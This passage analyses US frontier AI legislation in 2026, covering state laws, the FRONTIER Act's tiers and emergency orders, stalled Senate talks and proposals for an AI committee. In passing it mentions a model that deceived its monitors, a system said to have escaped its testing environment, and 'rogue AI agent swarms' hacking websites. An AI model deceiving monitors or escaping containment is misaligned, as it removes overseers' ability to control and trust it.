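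Even the Illinois audit is modest. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its entire framework and the model could be "still a risky thing to have out in the world." *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that an auditor can't check a vague promise, such as a statement that a company "may" consult outside experts.

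Much of this is true, and the move from liability to transparency best explains why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. But the laws also add to what companies were already doing. Previously, a developer could abandon a voluntary promise whenever a competitor got ahead. Under SB 53 it can still change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and until then the state can penalize it for breaking the old one. Before these laws, no state could require a developer to report that a model had deceived its own monitors, or to share an assessment of a model it had not released. That information would help legislators who later wanted to write stricter rules.

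The trade groups' opposition is also evidence that the laws have some effect. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 even though it did not include SB 1047's liability provisions, and NetChoice joined the opposition to SB 315. The groups may have feared later laws more than these ones. Illinois gave them some reason to, since it brought back audits less than a year after California had left them out.

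State legislators could decide what developers should disclose without also deciding whether other states could require more. In Congress, the Obernolte–Trahan bill contains duties similar to those in SB 53, but it is contested largely because it would also displace state laws. The weakness of the state laws cannot explain why they passed when no federal law did, because Congress could have copied SB 53 at any time since September 2025.

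## The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks of 2026

In June 2026 two members of the House tried to write a federal version of the state frontier laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In July they introduced a narrower and stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Senators were negotiating a separate bill. Neither bill had reached a committee vote when the House recessed in September until after the midterm elections.

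### The June draft and its critics

The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and covered job losses, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. Its duties for developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, closely followed those in California's SB 53, with the same deadlines and $500 million revenue test.

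The draft required more outside checking than SB 53. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, license private "independent verification organizations." Each large developer would have to hire one to check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

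In return, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. They would keep their general laws and their laws on how people use AI, and people could still sue under common law. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and offered in its place only a pilot project to design a template for documenting models.

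Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had started running advertisements against it in Trahan's state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The draft arguably met that test for frontier models, since its outside checks were stricter than anything in California or New York, but it failed the test on training data. Steinhauser also cited state child safety laws, but most of those govern how companies offer AI to the public and would probably have remained in force.

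Industry and labor groups opposed the draft too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Neither had much to gain from it. Employers would have to say in a mass-layoff notice if AI was a substantial factor, but most of the long workforce section called for surveys, forecasts and a study of possible help for displaced workers. Companies would get three years of relief from one kind of state law, but many had asked for permanent relief from most kinds.

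Trahan told reporters on June 9 that "something needs to happen this year," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party. They kept only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. They dropped the sections on workers, fraud and research, as well as the protections for whistleblowers.

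The new bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them. The table is based on *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
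| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government, and report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organization to judge, on a continuing basis, whether its safeguards are adequate |

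The spending tests partly close SB 53's loophole for well-funded laboratories with little revenue, but a developer with nothing to sell would still be exempt from the main duties.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a dangerous model fell below the compute limit, the department would need Congress's permission to cover it, whereas the European Commission can act alone. The sponsors probably wanted to assure small companies that no official could extend the law to them. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, praised the bill for leaving startups alone.

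### How the bill decides what is safe enough

A verification organization needs a standard for judging a developer's safeguards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls them acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an assessor believes that a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure that federal agencies use when they weigh the costs of a regulation, the expected loss is

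0.01 × 1,000 × $13 million = $130 million.

Customers pay far more than that each year to use a leading model, so the model would pass, even though many people would consider the same risk unacceptable. The bill does not require assessors to use dollars or specify how to estimate a probability that existing tests cannot measure. It leaves both problems to rules that the Commerce Department would have to write within 180 days, and to the methods that each verification organization proposes when it applies for a license. That is a sensible way to legislate while the science is unsettled, but members could not know how strict a standard they were voting for.

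The organizations would have mixed incentives. Developers would choose and hire them, and nobody could sue them over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. But the department would have to revoke an organization's license if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

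### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," a power that none of the three states has. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. To continue the ban, the secretary would have to publish a written finding, valid for 90 days, and make a new finding for each renewal. Disobeying could cost a company $10 million a day. An order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it through distillation.

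The secretary of commerce works for the president, who may have other quarrels with a developer, as President Trump did with Anthropic in 2026. The bill offers some protection against misuse of the secretary's power. A developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

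No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds that a catastrophe was imminent. This conflicts with the bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, so Congress could not pass both without reconciling them.

### Preemption and drafting problems in the July bill

The July bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and report incidents. Those are the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's training data law would probably survive. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

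The summary from Trahan's office does not mention the three-year limit, though in September Roll Call still described the bill's preemption as lasting three years. A narrow preemption clause with no end date might be worse for California than a broad one that expires, because the state legislature would always need permission from Congress to tighten its own frontier AI law.

The text has some drafting mistakes. It numbers its definitions but refers to them elsewhere by letter, probably because someone changed the format late. More seriously, it defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary." Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that a developer owns directly, so the subsidiary's revenue and spending would not count toward the thresholds. Members normally fix such errors at a markup.

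Safety groups liked the new version better. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had criticized the June draft but called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal so far, as quoted by Capitol Releases. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one "that can actually pass this Congress," as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

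The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), neither had acted on it by September.

### Trahan's November revision

In November 2026 Trahan revised the bill to make it a federal floor, which had been consumer groups' first choice and business groups' last choice in the privacy negotiations. The change removes the objection Carson and Steinhauser raised in June.

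It also removes the bill's main attraction for companies. Obernolte had presented the July version as a single standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and Democrat Scott Peters had supported it for the same reason. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that by the end of November the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, was again arguing for one national rulebook.

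A bill with a floor had almost no chance of passing in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. Trahan's revision makes more sense as an opening position for January, when Democrats will control the House. The revision would still give companies some relief if the federal rules were strict enough that most states saw no need to add to them, though companies could not count on that.

### The Cruz-Klobuchar talks

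The Senate's main bill, from Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, built on an earlier bill of theirs that the Commerce Committee had approved in the previous Congress. FedScoop reported that the committee passed a batch of bipartisan AI bills at the same markup, though disagreements between the parties were starting to show. IAPP quoted Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the committee, as later saying that seven bills from that Congress "kind of got stuck in the lame duck," the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

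Ted Cruz now chairs the committee and joined the talks. In his own plan, published in September 2025, he promised to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation," which would probably mean preempting state laws, according to Roll Call (2025). Cantwell, the senior Democrat, did not take part in the talks. She told the Senate in September 2026 that she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and that her colleagues should stop saying "the industry can do what it wants."

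On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. He expected any markup to come in the lame-duck session, but there was no sign of one by early December.

Cruz could have held a markup without Klobuchar's agreement, since Republicans have a majority on his committee. But a partisan bill would have failed on the floor for lack of 60 votes, and getting it there would have used up time and goodwill. The senators had not released a text by mid-September, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed mainly about developers' duties or about state laws, though Cruz's plan and Cantwell's objections suggest both.

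### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would set up a program in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and developers would have to take part before they could release a model. Hawley said in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

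The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have secure computers and weapons experts who can test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Trahan gave the best argument for using the Commerce Department when she said she wanted the work done in public view and not "buried inside the national security apparatus." Testing for weapons risks probably has to be secret, but most of what the FRONTIER Act would make companies publish does not. Congress could give each department the part it is better at, but sponsors and committees that have so far worked separately would have to agree.

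### September 2026

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were rushing to build systems that could improve themselves and eventually destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded by estimating the chance of human extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, the Center for AI Safety reported, though he considered current models low-risk. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out.

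Lawmakers also pointed to real incidents. When Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cosponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, she said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on the letter and on a new House caucus for small AI businesses, which also wanted to work on a federal framework. It noted that Congress's big bipartisan laws of recent years, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, mostly followed crises.

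The warnings and incidents led to letters, speeches and new groups of interested members, but no markup, which is roughly what one would expect if Congress needs a disaster before it acts. None of the incidents had killed anyone or shut down a city's power, and nobody could point to a victim like Elliston Berry, the Texas teenager who campaigned for the deepfake law.

### The case that Johnson and Trump made against a law

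Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down without the government's help, and that a moratorium on development would cause America to lose its lead over China.

The first argument overlooks competition among developers. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that don't, which is why some companies want a rule that binds all of them. Johnson's second argument is stronger, but it applies to a pause, which the leading bills did not propose. The FRONTIER Act would make companies publish a safety plan and hire auditors, and would let the government stop a model only in an emergency. Some members of Congress want more, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a pause on advanced AI. His proposal makes it easier for opponents to treat every safety bill as a step toward a pause.

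President Trump went further, calling the talk of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But the companies were asking for rules they expected their businesses to survive. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported Illinois's law that summer and already did much of what it required.

Trump also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," and he had a point. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take models offline. But an administration can choose whether to use such powers, and they do not require a company to make its test results public.

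### The White House accord

Johnson said in mid-September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On September 29, the day Cruz and Klobuchar admitted their talks had stalled, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

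On paper, these commitments partly overlap with the FRONTIER Act. The companies get auditors and common standards sooner than a law could have delivered them. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company can drop them when they become expensive, and no court can fine it for doing so.

The accord probably made a law less likely in 2026, because undecided members could say the problem was already being handled. It may help in the longer run, because it gives Congress industry rules to codify, as Senator Thom Tillis had suggested. A company that has already hired an auditor also has less reason to fight a law that requires one.

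### Whether leaders or committees stopped the bills

The House committees had little time to act on the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it just before the August recess, and the House met for only a few weeks in September before recessing again for six weeks. The bill's supporters could not have used a discharge petition either, because House rules allow one only after a committee has held a bill for 30 days on which the House is in session.

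But the Speaker controls much of that calendar, and leaders' opposition explains more of the House's inaction than committee pace does. Johnson made clear in September that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which he did not shorten. He could also decide how long the Science Committee kept the bill. A committee has little reason to hurry with a bill the Speaker opposes, so its slow pace may simply reflect his opposition.

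Senate leaders, by contrast, supported the main bill. Thune, who decides what reaches the floor, was writing it himself with the committee chair's help. It stalled anyway, because the two parties could not agree on its contents and neither could reach 60 votes alone. Trump's hostility may have made Republicans less willing to compromise, since they would have been making concessions for a bill he might veto.

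The Senate's 2024 AI bills expired while waiting for floor votes, so slow committees do not explain their failure either. The Senate can also pass an AI bill when members agree on it. In January 2026 it passed one that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, according to Steptoe (2026). The House had not passed the bill by June.

### Fourteen committees with a claim on frontier AI

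At least seven committees in each chamber have a claim on some part of frontier AI.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Technical standards and research | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Testing by the Energy Department | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
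| Shutdown orders by Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Lawsuits, crimes and copyright | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Layoff notices and workplace rules | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Chip exports | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |

The June draft covered something in nearly every row of this table. Obernolte and Trahan cut it down to the Commerce Department's work, which left two House committees with claims to it. That was a gain, but the cut also removed the layoff notices and whistleblower protections for workers that might have won union support.

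Two committees can duplicate each other's work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) had its own bill to create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of the same month would have written the department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, and the July version gave the main job to a new under secretary, also in Commerce. A chair who wanted to resolve the overlap could probably do so quickly, but each would have to accept that the other committee might get credit for the law.

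Because jurisdiction overlapped, members with similar aims wrote separate bills for separate departments in 2026, and none of the bills gathered enough support. This split in effort did more damage than fights over jurisdiction, which did not clearly cause any bill to fail.

### Proposals for a new AI committee

Several Democrats want a new committee to bring this work together. In September Ruben Gallego, citing Coxon's resignation, asked Thune and Chuck Schumer to set up a bipartisan select committee when the next Congress begins (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Ted Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a select committee there if they won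 the majority.

After the election, the idea became part of a contest for the Senate Democratic leadership. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer for majority leader and has made regulating AI a large part of his campaign (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, asking for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of models and suggesting a select committee (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without people in control.

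In reply, Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). He also wanted mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who supports him, wants a joint committee modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

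A House majority can create a select committee on its first day by including it in the chamber's rules. A Senate resolution can face a filibuster, so a select committee there would probably need some Republican votes. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee, but they can do so by a resolution that does not go to the president.

### What a new committee could and could not do

Unlike the atomic energy committee, most select committees can only hold hearings and write reports. In his letter, Hickenlooper says his committee should have "power and resources" but would also "complement" the existing ones. He does not say whether it could send bills to the floor. Van Hollen wants his committee to help develop legislation while the permanent committees keep their oversight role.

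That caution is understandable, because both men need the support of the chairs who would lose power. Cantwell, who has worked on AI bills for years, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January and would have good reason to object if a new panel took the subject away from it. A select committee on AI could include Cantwell and the senior members of Judiciary and Homeland Security, much as Brien McMahon's special committee included members of rival committees in 1945.

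A committee without the power to approve bills might delay legislation, since members could put off decisions until it had reported. Schumer's forums had that effect in 2023. A committee with full power would avoid the delay and settle disputes such as whether Commerce or Energy should test models. But it would also give the industry a single group of members to lobby, as happened with atomic energy.

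Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda so that Democrats could "hit the ground running." That implies he would rely mainly on the existing committees. Using them would be faster if the chairs cooperate, since they already have staff and draft bills.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) want the next leader to do the Senate's AI work in public. They run an AI policy group that objected to Schumer's closed forums in 2023. They are less concerned about which committee does the work, and either a select committee or the Commerce Committee would meet their demand if it held normal public hearings.

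### The Democratic majorities due in January 2027

Senate Democrats were debating in late November how to put AI safeguards in place quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. In exit polls, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, Hickok and Rotenberg note. Many of those voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about frontier models.

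The change of majority ends Johnson's control of the House floor. In September the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, so a version of her bill has a good chance of a vote. If it moves quickly in 2027 after stalling in 2026, that will be strong evidence that Johnson's opposition was the main obstacle in the House.

The Senate will be harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, which would leave them at least four votes short of ending a filibuster. Hawley is an obvious candidate to supply one, but other Republicans may ask for preemption in return, and Trahan has just removed it from her bill. Democrats also disagree about whether to require audits, make developers liable for harm or ban some kinds of research, and asking for more will lose them Republican votes.

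Trump remains president until January 2029. To override his veto, the 56 Senate Democrats would all have to vote together and win over 11 Republicans, and the House would also need a two-thirds majority. He might accept a law that turned his accord into binding rules and let him claim credit. Otherwise, Democrats' best chance may be to put a short frontier AI section in the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely want to veto and which already includes chip controls that Nvidia opposed.
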